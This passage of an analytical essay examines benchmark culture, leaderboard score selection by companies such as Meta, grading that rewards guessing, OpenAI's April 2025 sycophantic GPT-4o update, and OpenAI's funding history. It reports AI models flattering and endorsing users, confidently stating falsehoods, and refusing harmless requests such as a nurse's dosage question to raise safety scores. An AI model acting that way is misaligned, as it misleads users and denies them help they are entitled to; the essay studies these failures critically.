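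All of the examples that Lotfi and colleagues give succeeded in the end, and they accept that nobody can list the ideas that were abandoned. They compare their position to that of conservationists, who want to protect many species because they cannot tell which ones will prove essential. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not show how large the loss is or how much money a field should spend on methods that currently perform worse. One of their cases suggests that reviewers were more flexible than the theory implies. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, an influential way of producing realistic images, explicitly did not claim better results than existing methods. One reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough, but the conference accepted it.

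### Why shared tests worked

Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most of the criticisms of them. Critics say benchmarks entrench social biases, depend on badly paid labour and favour large companies, and Hardt writes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that "all of this is true". But benchmarks also drove the field's progress, and Hardt thinks this success needs a scientific explanation.

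There was good reason to expect benchmarks to fail. If thousands of researchers keep adjusting their programs to do well on one test set, some programs will exploit its accidental features, and their scores will overstate what they can do. In theory, this can make a test worthless once the number of attempts far exceeds the number of test items.

In practice, rankings have held up well. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model did worse on it, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of overfitting in a large set of public programming contests. In 2024, Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt assembled a dataset as large as ImageNet but with different categories and much noisier labels. When they trained the best-known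 ImageNet designs on it, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

A researcher who relied on ImageNet to choose between two designs usually chose the better one, even though the scores were too high. The evidence for this comes mostly from classification tasks, and the finding may not hold for chatbots, whose training data can include the test questions. It also does not show whether recognising photographs was the right problem to work on. A test can rank models reliably and still lack construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the quality people say it measures.

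According to Lotfi and colleagues' summary, the statistician David Donoho attributes the field's speed to "frictionless reproducibility". When researchers share data and code and compete on a common task, anyone can check a result and build on it within days. Recht agrees that this works, but argues that because thousands of people try small variations and keep whatever raises the score, the field advances quickly on problems where small steps improve the score and neglects the rest.

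Benchmarks have also helped unpopular ideas. The statistical speech program of 1987 and AlexNet could both beat methods that most experts preferred because the contest did not depend on the experts' opinion. A purely organic system might have kept them out for longer. Peer reviewers have their own fashions, and in early AI, which had no strong tests, a few famous people decided who got money. Koch himself, in the University of Chicago's *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, asks whether effective science needs peer review at all.

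The best argument for benchmark-driven research is its results. It produced AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. By 2026 general-purpose models could write large programs and prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove. François Chollet, a prominent software engineer at Google, had told Koch and Peterson that scaling was already bringing diminishing returns, but models have improved greatly since then. Part of that improvement came from another technique, training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. This suggests that the field was less stuck than its critics feared, although the new technique also works best where answers can be scored automatically.

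Lotfi and colleagues reply that benchmarks helped identify good ideas but did not create them. Hinton and a few others had kept working on neural networks through decades when most of the field had lost interest. The reply seems right, but this history also shows that unfashionable work could survive the benchmark era, at least up to 2012, when a university group could still compete with a couple of graphics cards.

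### Questions without an answer key

The case for benchmarks is strongest where somebody can know the right answer. A photograph either contains a bird or it doesn't, and the rules of Go determine who has won. Lotfi and colleagues argue that researchers used to want machines that behave intelligently, and now also want them to be safe, interpretable (people can understand why they do what they do) and aligned with human values. People have to agree on what these words mean before anyone can score machines on them, and so far they have not. Fairness is an example of how hard this can be. In 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova proved that several common definitions of a fair risk score generally cannot all hold at once if the groups have different underlying rates of the predicted outcome.

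A refusal test measures how often a model declines harmful requests. A developer can raise the score by making the model decline more of everything, including a nurse's question about the largest safe dose of a drug. Decades of use showed that higher image recognition scores went with better products, but nobody has yet shown the same for most safety scores. If researchers settle on a safety score too early, they may stop looking for what they should be measuring.

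The opposite view is that safety needs more measurement. Developers made chatbots better behaved by training them on people's ratings of their answers, and could tell this worked by comparing the ratings before and after. Lotfi and colleagues agree that metrics are necessary and object only to using unvalidated ones to decide what counts as good research. Their division between the two kinds of question is also too neat. Whether a model obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page is a safety question with a definite answer, and a benchmark suits it well. The mistake is to add up a dozen such tests and treat the total as a measure of safety.

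They also argue that caution has little downside, because if they are wrong the field loses only some efficiency. But if dangerous systems arrive soon, slowly pursuing several approaches to find better concepts could do more harm than using an early, imperfect test that catches some of the failures.

### A lost aim or a workable one

AI research, like nanotechnology, has no charter or directors, so the three conditions for goal displacement apply to it only loosely. Its founders also had more than one aim. Those who wanted to understand the mind lost support for their project, and Chollet told Koch and Peterson that the field was now "doing engineering". But DARPA had announced its new terms openly, so the change in what it funded was closer to goal succession than to goal displacement. Those who wanted capable machines got a version of their aim that they could work on, and it succeeded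 beyond what most of them expected.

It is unclear whether researchers would give up a score that no longer served this aim. They have often replaced benchmarks that had become too easy, but this is only weak evidence that they still regard any particular test as a means. They usually replaced one score with another, and someone who valued high scores for their own sake would do the same. Reviewers who demand results on a familiar dataset, whether or not it suits the method, are better evidence of displacement, but so far we know about them mainly from researchers' own descriptions of peer review. A count of rejected papers that solved a recognised problem without improving a score would be more informative.

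On the whole, benchmarks gave researchers a practical way to pursue one of the field's aims, to some detriment of the others. The danger is greater when people treat the scores as evidence of something wider. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examines the benchmarks that companies highlight when they present new models. The creators of many of these benchmarks paid little attention to construct validity and presented results as progress towards general intelligence. They claimed to measure knowledge or reasoning broadly, but tested mostly science and mathematics. A company that aims to benefit humanity can use such a score to learn that its new model is better at mathematics, but it needs other evidence to find out whether the model benefits people.

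## How scores and user ratings steer model releases

By the end of training, a developer usually has several candidate versions of a model, each slightly better than the others at some tasks. Scores and user ratings can influence which version it releases, which test results it publishes and, earlier, what its engineers reward in training. This influence is not always goal displacement, because a company can advertise its most flattering scores and still choose its models on other grounds. It comes much closer to treating a score as a goal in itself if it releases a high-scoring model that its own staff have reason to think will serve people worse.

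### Picking the best of 27 versions

The best-known leaderboard based on users' votes opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors vote between pairs of anonymous models, and a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts their votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. A model that leads another by 20 points should win about 53 per cent of their contests, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64 per cent.

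*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, saw the scores, and published only the version they preferred. To trace these versions, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests in early 2025 and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves. They attributed 27 versions to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 to Google, and none to academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

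Publishing only the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality, because every score is an estimate from a limited number of votes and some versions get lucky. Suppose that all 27 versions are equally good and deserve 1,400 points. Suppose also that the errors in their scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.0 standard deviations above the middle:

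expected top score = 1,400 + 2.0 × 10 = 1,420

A rival that submits one equally good version can expect a score of 1,400, while the company can expect 20 points more without having improved anything. Submitting two versions would add about 6 points and submitting ten would add about 15, so the first few extra attempts help most.

An error of 10 points is realistic for a short test. If a model faces evenly matched opponents whose scores are well established, its score has an error of about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 points after 3,000.

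Singh and colleagues also tried the method themselves by submitting two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from that noise. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that wide, so one version was probably better at winning votes.

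The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the gain in their simulation: about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena's simulation put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting Arena's side, argues that the larger figures depend entirely on how widely Singh and colleagues assumed the scores would vary.

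The best-of-27 calculation depends on its assumed error in the same way. The highest of 50 draws lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the middle, so Arena's 11 points imply an error of roughly 5 points for each version. With that error, the best of 27 would gain about 10 points instead of 20. New votes reduce the gain further. If a version's score is 20 points too high after 1,000 votes and the version then collects 4,000 more, the combined score will be only about 4 points too high.

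The note also distinguishes a lucky score from a better model. If the 27 versions really differ, a test that identifies the one people prefer works as intended. The leaderboard's operators, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, call it "a positive thing" if testing helps companies satisfy millions of people's preferences. The strength of this defence depends on what voters reward. A company that selects for votes will get more accurate answers if voters notice accuracy, and longer or more flattering ones if they prefer those.

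Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena has its reputation to protect. Arena denies favouring large companies, pointing out that it published its rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024 and tested nine for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues believe that only some providers knew they could test many versions at once. Both may be right, since a rule open to everyone can still mostly benefit companies with the staff to use it.

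Companies also receive some of the questions and votes their models attract. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data. When they raised the share of leaderboard data in a small model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions in the leaderboard's style, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that a language model grades ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The experiment still matters for goal displacement because a company that trained this way would be changing its product to suit the leaderboard.

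Arena has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows every provider to test several versions of a model privately. But if a company tested a model before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This removes most of the advantage from picking a version that scored well by luck, but a company can still tune a model to please voters.

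### Llama 4 and the version nobody could download

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), promoted the Maverick model by citing a leaderboard score of 1,417 achieved by an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download. As Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised versions and Meta had labelled this one experimental, but Meta did not explain that the score did not apply to the public model.

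Within days, the leaderboard's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. That version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". They then tested the public version, which finished below several models that had been available for months, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A user quoted there said it ranked 32nd.

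Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to the low ranking in an interview with the podcaster Patel. In the passage Willison quotes, he said many benchmarks were easy to game and that it was "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top. He said the released model had no such tuning, and that Meta would judge its models mainly by what people wanted from its products.

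Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained its models on the test questions. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) quotes a Meta executive's denial from April 2025: "that's simply not true and we would never do that".

When leaving Meta, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and, as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun also said that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole group. LeCun was not a neutral insider, since he had hardly worked on Meta's language models after the first Llama and thought the approach a dead end. But his central point agrees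 with Meta's own announcement, which cited the score of a different version from the one it released.

Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's 27 private versions, so nobody outside the company knows how much Meta gained by picking the best one. Zuckerberg's explanation suggests that deliberate tuning mattered more than luck.

If the released model had no such tuning, the leaderboard influenced Meta's advertising and some of its engineers' work, but not the product. In that case, the announcement was misleading but not an example of goal displacement. Releasing the chattier version to everyone would have been better evidence of displacement, if Meta's staff thought it was worse for users. Zuckerberg's reported anger could mean that he cared about more than the score, or that he was embarrassed when outsiders found out.

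### Which results companies publish

A company can also mislead people with correct scores. Suppose two companies have equally good models and run the same 20 tests, and each model wins ten by small margins. If each company publishes only the tests its model won, both announcements will show the company's own model ahead on every test listed.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2 per cent) appeared in only one company's announcements and 89 in the announcement of a single model. Even the most popular, a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Customers who read two companies' announcements will therefore often find few scores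 they can compare.

Choosing which rival models to compare against has a similar effect. Weiss reports that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, it announced that the model beat older OpenAI and Anthropic models on some tests. It did not say how the model compared with those companies' latest models, which were ahead on at least one coding leaderboard.

Some of this variety has innocent causes. A model that generates video needs different tests from one that writes programs, and companies drop a test once their models get nearly everything right. Baack and colleagues also left out the longer technical documents that often accompany a release and may contain more results. Their figures therefore describe the tests companies chose to publicise, which the researchers think are unlikely to match the tests companies use internally.

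Companies sometimes present the same test as a measure of different abilities. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that used it described it as a programming test. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or of the ability to act as an agent. xAI first labelled it "Coding" and later "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Programming requires reasoning, so some of these labels are defensible. But when a company changes the label and keeps the test, readers may think the company has measured a new ability.

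Companies also kept using a test after researchers had found faults in it. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of difficult academic questions, mostly in science and mathematics. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29 per cent of the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of mentions of the test in company announcements came after that report.

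Those subjects, together with medicine, make up about 18 per cent of the test. If the error rate is the same across all of them, their faulty answers affect about 5 per cent of the test. Like SuperGLUE, such a test can still separate weak models from strong ones, but a lead of two points means little. The test's makers have since produced a refined version with 1,000 questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis was using that version by October 2026, according to its *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026).

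The people who write the tests increasingly work in the industry. Among benchmarks published in 2025 and highlighted by Western developers, 64.5 per cent of authors had company affiliations. OpenAI alone promoted ten of its own benchmarks. A developer often knows best which new abilities need a test, and academics may lack the money to build one. But a company that writes a test, runs it and decides whether to publish the result could favour its own model at each step.

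### Tests that reward guessing

Benchmarks can affect a model if engineers use them to decide which changes to keep. One suspected result is hallucination, the tendency of language models to confidently state plausible falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of grading tests encourages it.

Some errors arise before grading matters. A model learning to predict text cannot work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from a general pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training is supposed to teach the model to say when it doesn't know, and Kalai and colleagues blame the limited success of that training on the tests used to grade models.

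Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the chance that a guess is right is *p*, its expected score is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

When a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets 10 right, and scores 70. The second model ranks higher even though it gave 30 wrong answers and the first gave none. Engineers who keep whichever changes raise the score will therefore keep those that make a model guess, even if nobody wants it to guess.

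Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a guess is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above the stated threshold. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the penalty is 1 point. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average, and the model should give it. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the penalty is 9 points, and the same answer is worth minus 3 points on average. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1 point would cut the guessing model's score from 70 to 40 and leave the cautious model at 60.

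Some school examinations deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose adding this rule to the benchmarks that developers already care about, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence while many others reward guessing. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, though its grading guide might still rank an honest "I don't know" below an answer with mistakes. Ten is a small sample, and they did not measure how much developers rely on these scores in training.

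Later results show that developers can reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge and reports the share of questions a model gets wrong, rather than declines, among those it does not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, a rate of 59 per cent means that it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines the other 16, while a rate of 4 per cent means about 2 wrong answers.

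Gemini 4 Carbon also led the firm's overall ranking in October, so a model can score well without guessing at nearly every opportunity. Developers can therefore resist the pressure that Kalai and colleagues describe. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is striking because three of the four people who wrote the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI, so some of its staff had understood the problem for over a year. But the company may think that users want a best guess they can check, or it may have found that more caution makes the model refuse questions it could have answered. The case for displacement would be much stronger if OpenAI had built a more cautious version, judged it better for users, and rejected it because it scored lower.

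### An update that users liked

Such inside evidence does exist for OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

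OpenAI refined the model by having it write many answers, rating them automatically, and adjusting it to make highly rated answers more likely. Each rating was a weighted combination of signals, such as whether the answer was correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably increased sycophancy.

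Before OpenAI launched the update, the results of its automatic tests generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Users seemed to like the update. Some staff who tried the model by hand had concerns, mostly about its tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, but some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's published guidelines for the model discouraged it.

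OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these subjective doubts. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

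This case comes close to meeting the three conditions for goal displacement. OpenAI had said publicly that the model should be useful without being sycophantic, it had adopted users' ratings to find out what was useful, and it followed the ratings when they conflicted with its testers' judgement. But the decision-makers did not face a clear conflict that they understood. The testers' vague feeling about tone was much weaker evidence than the clinic pilots available to the imaginary laboratory's directors. OpenAI also reversed its decision within days of learning more, as people do when they value a measure as a means. However, it did so under heavy public criticism, so the reversal does not show what the company would have done about a subtler fault that users enjoyed and journalists overlooked.

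In its first statement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". Someone who clicks a thumbs-up judges a single answer, and may learn only weeks later that the advice was bad. A company that wants to know whether its product helps people has to wait for that later evidence or rely on someone's judgement in the meantime.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and users' reactions looked good.
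- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the launch process.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who had agreed to give direct feedback.
- The company would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise matters most because it gives testers' judgement formal weight even when scores are good. But it leaves managers to decide when a tester's concern is serious enough to stop a launch. The best evidence that the promise had changed OpenAI's decisions would be a launch it delayed because testers objected, despite good ratings.

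### Advertised scores and private decisions

Zuckerberg responded to criticism of Llama 4 by saying that a company should follow the value people find in its products instead of public benchmarks. OpenAI similarly trusted users' reactions when it launched the GPT-4o update. User ratings are harder to dismiss than a leaderboard because they come from the people the product is for, but they can still diverge from what is good for them. A company that ignores public scores may therefore still be pursuing a misleading measure, which outsiders cannot examine.

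Outsiders can compare a company's announcement with the model it released, as the leaderboard's operators did with Llama 4. They can test released models for guessing or flattery and, if they collect enough anonymous contests, estimate how many versions a company has tried. They usually can't find out which candidates the company rejected, how those candidates performed on its private tests, who objected to a launch, or whether anyone's bonus depended on a score. Without this information, they can't tell whether a model guesses too often because of a deliberate choice, a technical difficulty or a preference for high scores.

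As with the earlier research organisations, the cases that become public are the striking ones. OpenAI described its launch decision in such detail because the update had failed publicly, in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. A company has little reason to publish an account when it quietly withholds a model because of testers' doubts, or when managers overrule the testers and no one notices the harm.

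## How the need for money changed OpenAI's aims

Companies want high scores partly because scores attract investors, who can influence a company's aims far more directly than a leaderboard can. The sociologists James Thompson and William McEwen argued in 1958 that no organisation sets its goals alone, because it needs outside support to pursue them. An organisation can compete for that support, bargain for it, co-opt outsiders as the Tennessee Valley Authority did, or form a coalition with them. Each of these gives outsiders more say over its goals than the one before.

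Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed the idea of resource dependence in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). It describes how those who supply an organisation with money, equipment or staff gain influence over its aims. Suppliers have the most power when the organisation badly needs the resource and has few other sources, and when they can freely decide who gets it.

Dependence on outside money can lead to goal displacement in stages. An organisation needs money it cannot generate itself, and a funder offers it on a condition. The managers accept because they would otherwise have to give up the aim. They then hire staff and sign contracts that they can afford only if the funding continues, which makes the next condition harder to refuse. The money is still a means at this stage, but it has become the end once managers reject plans that would serve the aim because those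 plans endanger the funding.

OpenAI is an unusually well-documented case. Its non-profit has to file public tax returns, and a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, revealed years of private emails.

### A laboratory that could refuse terms

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit that would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). It said that freedom from financial obligations would let its researchers concentrate on doing good. It would encourage them to publish their work and share any patents with the world. Donors had pledged $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the launch text as calling for AI to be spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely".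 The copy now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

The emails suggest that the founders meant much of this. Sam Altman, later the chief executive, wrote to Musk in June 2015 that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

In its early years, OpenAI could also turn down a supplier's conditions. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's products to other developers. Musk replied that the offer made him feel nauseous, and Altman had also disliked the promotion clause. Within days Microsoft was willing to go ahead with a $50 million deal that required no promotion and could be ended by either side at any time. OpenAI could have refused the deal altogether because it had other donors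 and modest needs.

OpenAI's commitment to openness was weaker. In January 2016, three weeks after the launch, the research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and the other leaders that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in reply to Musk's lawsuit, as evidence that the mission had never required it to give away its most advanced technology. The published quotation stopped just before a parenthesis in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". For at least one founder, openness was partly a way to attract staff.

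### From donations to investors

By 2017 the researchers had learned how to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, and Sutskever estimated that a laboratory now needed a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. That July he wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. According to OpenAI (2024), in an account published that December, the non-profit raised $137 million in cash donations, plus computing credits and discounts. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cost about $10 billion, and the cash donations came to 1.4 per cent of that.

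Musk agreed that donations would not be enough. In 2017 he and the other leaders discussed setting up a for-profit company, but he wanted majority ownership and control, and they refused. He left the board in February 2018. That December, according to a timeline OpenAI published, he told the others to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

OpenAI then created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps would go to the non-profit. Investors and employees signed agreements that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest, and those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

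Despite these serious safeguards, the need for money soon changed OpenAI's work. In March 2019 it was developing new technology but no commercial products, and it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had built safe AGI. By 2020, OpenAI later explained, it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before AGI to raise more capital, "so we built our first product".

This is a clear case of resource dependence, but not yet of goal displacement. OpenAI also says that selling a product taught it how safety problems in the real world differ from those in the laboratory, and let people benefit sooner. ChatGPT followed in 2022 and had more than 300 million weekly users two years later, most of whom paid nothing. Because the product served both the mission and the investors, the decision to build it is not evidence of which mattered more to OpenAI.

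### The board against its suppliers

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, by then OpenAI's largest investor and the supplier of its computing power, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman had returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

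*OpenAI's evolution examined amid Musk lawsuit*, from the University of Auckland, summarises a paper on OpenAI's history by the legal scholars Alexandra Andhov and Ian Murray. Andhov attributes Altman's return to pressure from investors, mainly Microsoft, and concludes that a board's formal powers are only as effective as the people exercising them. The staff mattered at least as much. They were the resource OpenAI could least easily replace, and many had a financial stake that would have lost value if the company had collapsed. Like Lassalle, Altman had power that the rules did not give him, because his colleagues thought him indispensable.

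The episode is weaker evidence about aims than about power. The board never presented its decision as a choice between the mission and money, and The Decoder describes a dispute over Altman's leadership and influence. Employees could also have sincerely believed that the dismissal threatened the mission. But the directors had a legal duty to put the mission first, and OpenAI's funders and employees made it impossible for them to carry out their decision. Any later board would have to take that into account before trying again.

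### Conditions on the money

In late 2024 OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion. According to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), this money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company whose investors could own shares without a cap on profits. The board announced a plan for this change that December. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the non-profit would hold shares in it and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors wanted to back it but needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

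A group of lawyers, non-profit organisations and former employees objected to the conversion in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), addressed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. OpenAI still faced pressure to finish the conversion. A $22.5 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

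OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions. The table draws on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission outranks profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Non-profit's control | Over management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints and can remove directors, and can halt the release of a model |
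| Government of AGI | Reserved for the non-profit | No special right | No special right |
| Profits above the caps | All go to the non-profit | No caps | No caps, but more shares for the non-profit if their value rises tenfold in 15 years |
| Non-profit's share | About 2 per cent | Roughly 9–19 per cent | 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion |

The attorneys general won back much of what the December plan would have given up. OpenAI needed them not to object, just as it needed investors' money, and both groups set conditions. Relying on outsiders can therefore protect an organisation's aims as well as erode them, depending on what the outsiders want.

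Microsoft benefited from the restructuring. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI. Microsoft's earlier rights had excluded AGI so that the non-profit could decide not to sell it.

Whether the non-profit gained or lost money depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. OpenAI has not published the details of its caps, so suppose that they would have limited all investors and employees to $1 trillion in total. Ignoring the non-profit's small earlier stake and its right to extra shares, the two arrangements would give it:

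old terms: total value − $1 trillion, if that is more than zero

new terms: 0.26 × total value

If OpenAI generates $800 billion, the non-profit gets nothing under the old terms and $208 billion under the new ones. At $5 trillion, it gets $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The new terms are better for the non-profit unless OpenAI generates more than about $1.35 trillion, the kind of extraordinary success the caps were meant for. In 2019, OpenAI expected that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff.

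### The mission in nine tax filings

American charities must describe their mission in their annual tax return, and the authorities can use the description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026) extracted these descriptions from OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

| Tax years | Mission statement |
|---|---|
| 2016–17 | To benefit "humanity as a whole", free from the need for a financial return; to help the world build safe AI and spread its benefits widely and evenly; to share plans and capabilities openly |
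| 2018–19 | Omits the passage on working as part of a larger community and sharing openly |
| 2020 | Omits "as a whole" |
| 2021 | OpenAI's mission is now to build general-purpose AI itself and to "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022–23 | Adds "safely", so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

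The last version of the mission mentions neither safety nor freedom from the need for financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of non-profit accountability whom Gioino quotes, sees the change as a signal that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. Gioino adds that every earlier tax return contained the word "safely", but in her list of the texts it appears only in 2022 and 2023. The versions before those included the phrase "safe" AI, so safety had been part of the mission from the beginning.

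The dates in this series are a poor guide to when OpenAI's aims changed. OpenAI's 2019 announcement already contained the sentence in the 2024 return, but with a second half in which OpenAI said it would do this mainly by trying to build safe AGI and sharing what came of it. The 2024 deletion therefore brought the return closer to the 2019 wording, but without the half that mentioned safety. OpenAI maintains that its words and approach changed "to serve the same goal".

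OpenAI's tax returns for 2019 to 2023 described a mission unconstrained by the need for a financial return, while OpenAI was taking investors' money and building products to show that it could earn revenue. OpenAI could answer that the statement described only the non-profit, which owed investors nothing, but most of the staff worked for the for-profit company. Such a gap between a formal statement and what an organisation does is called decoupling, and at OpenAI it lasted about five years.

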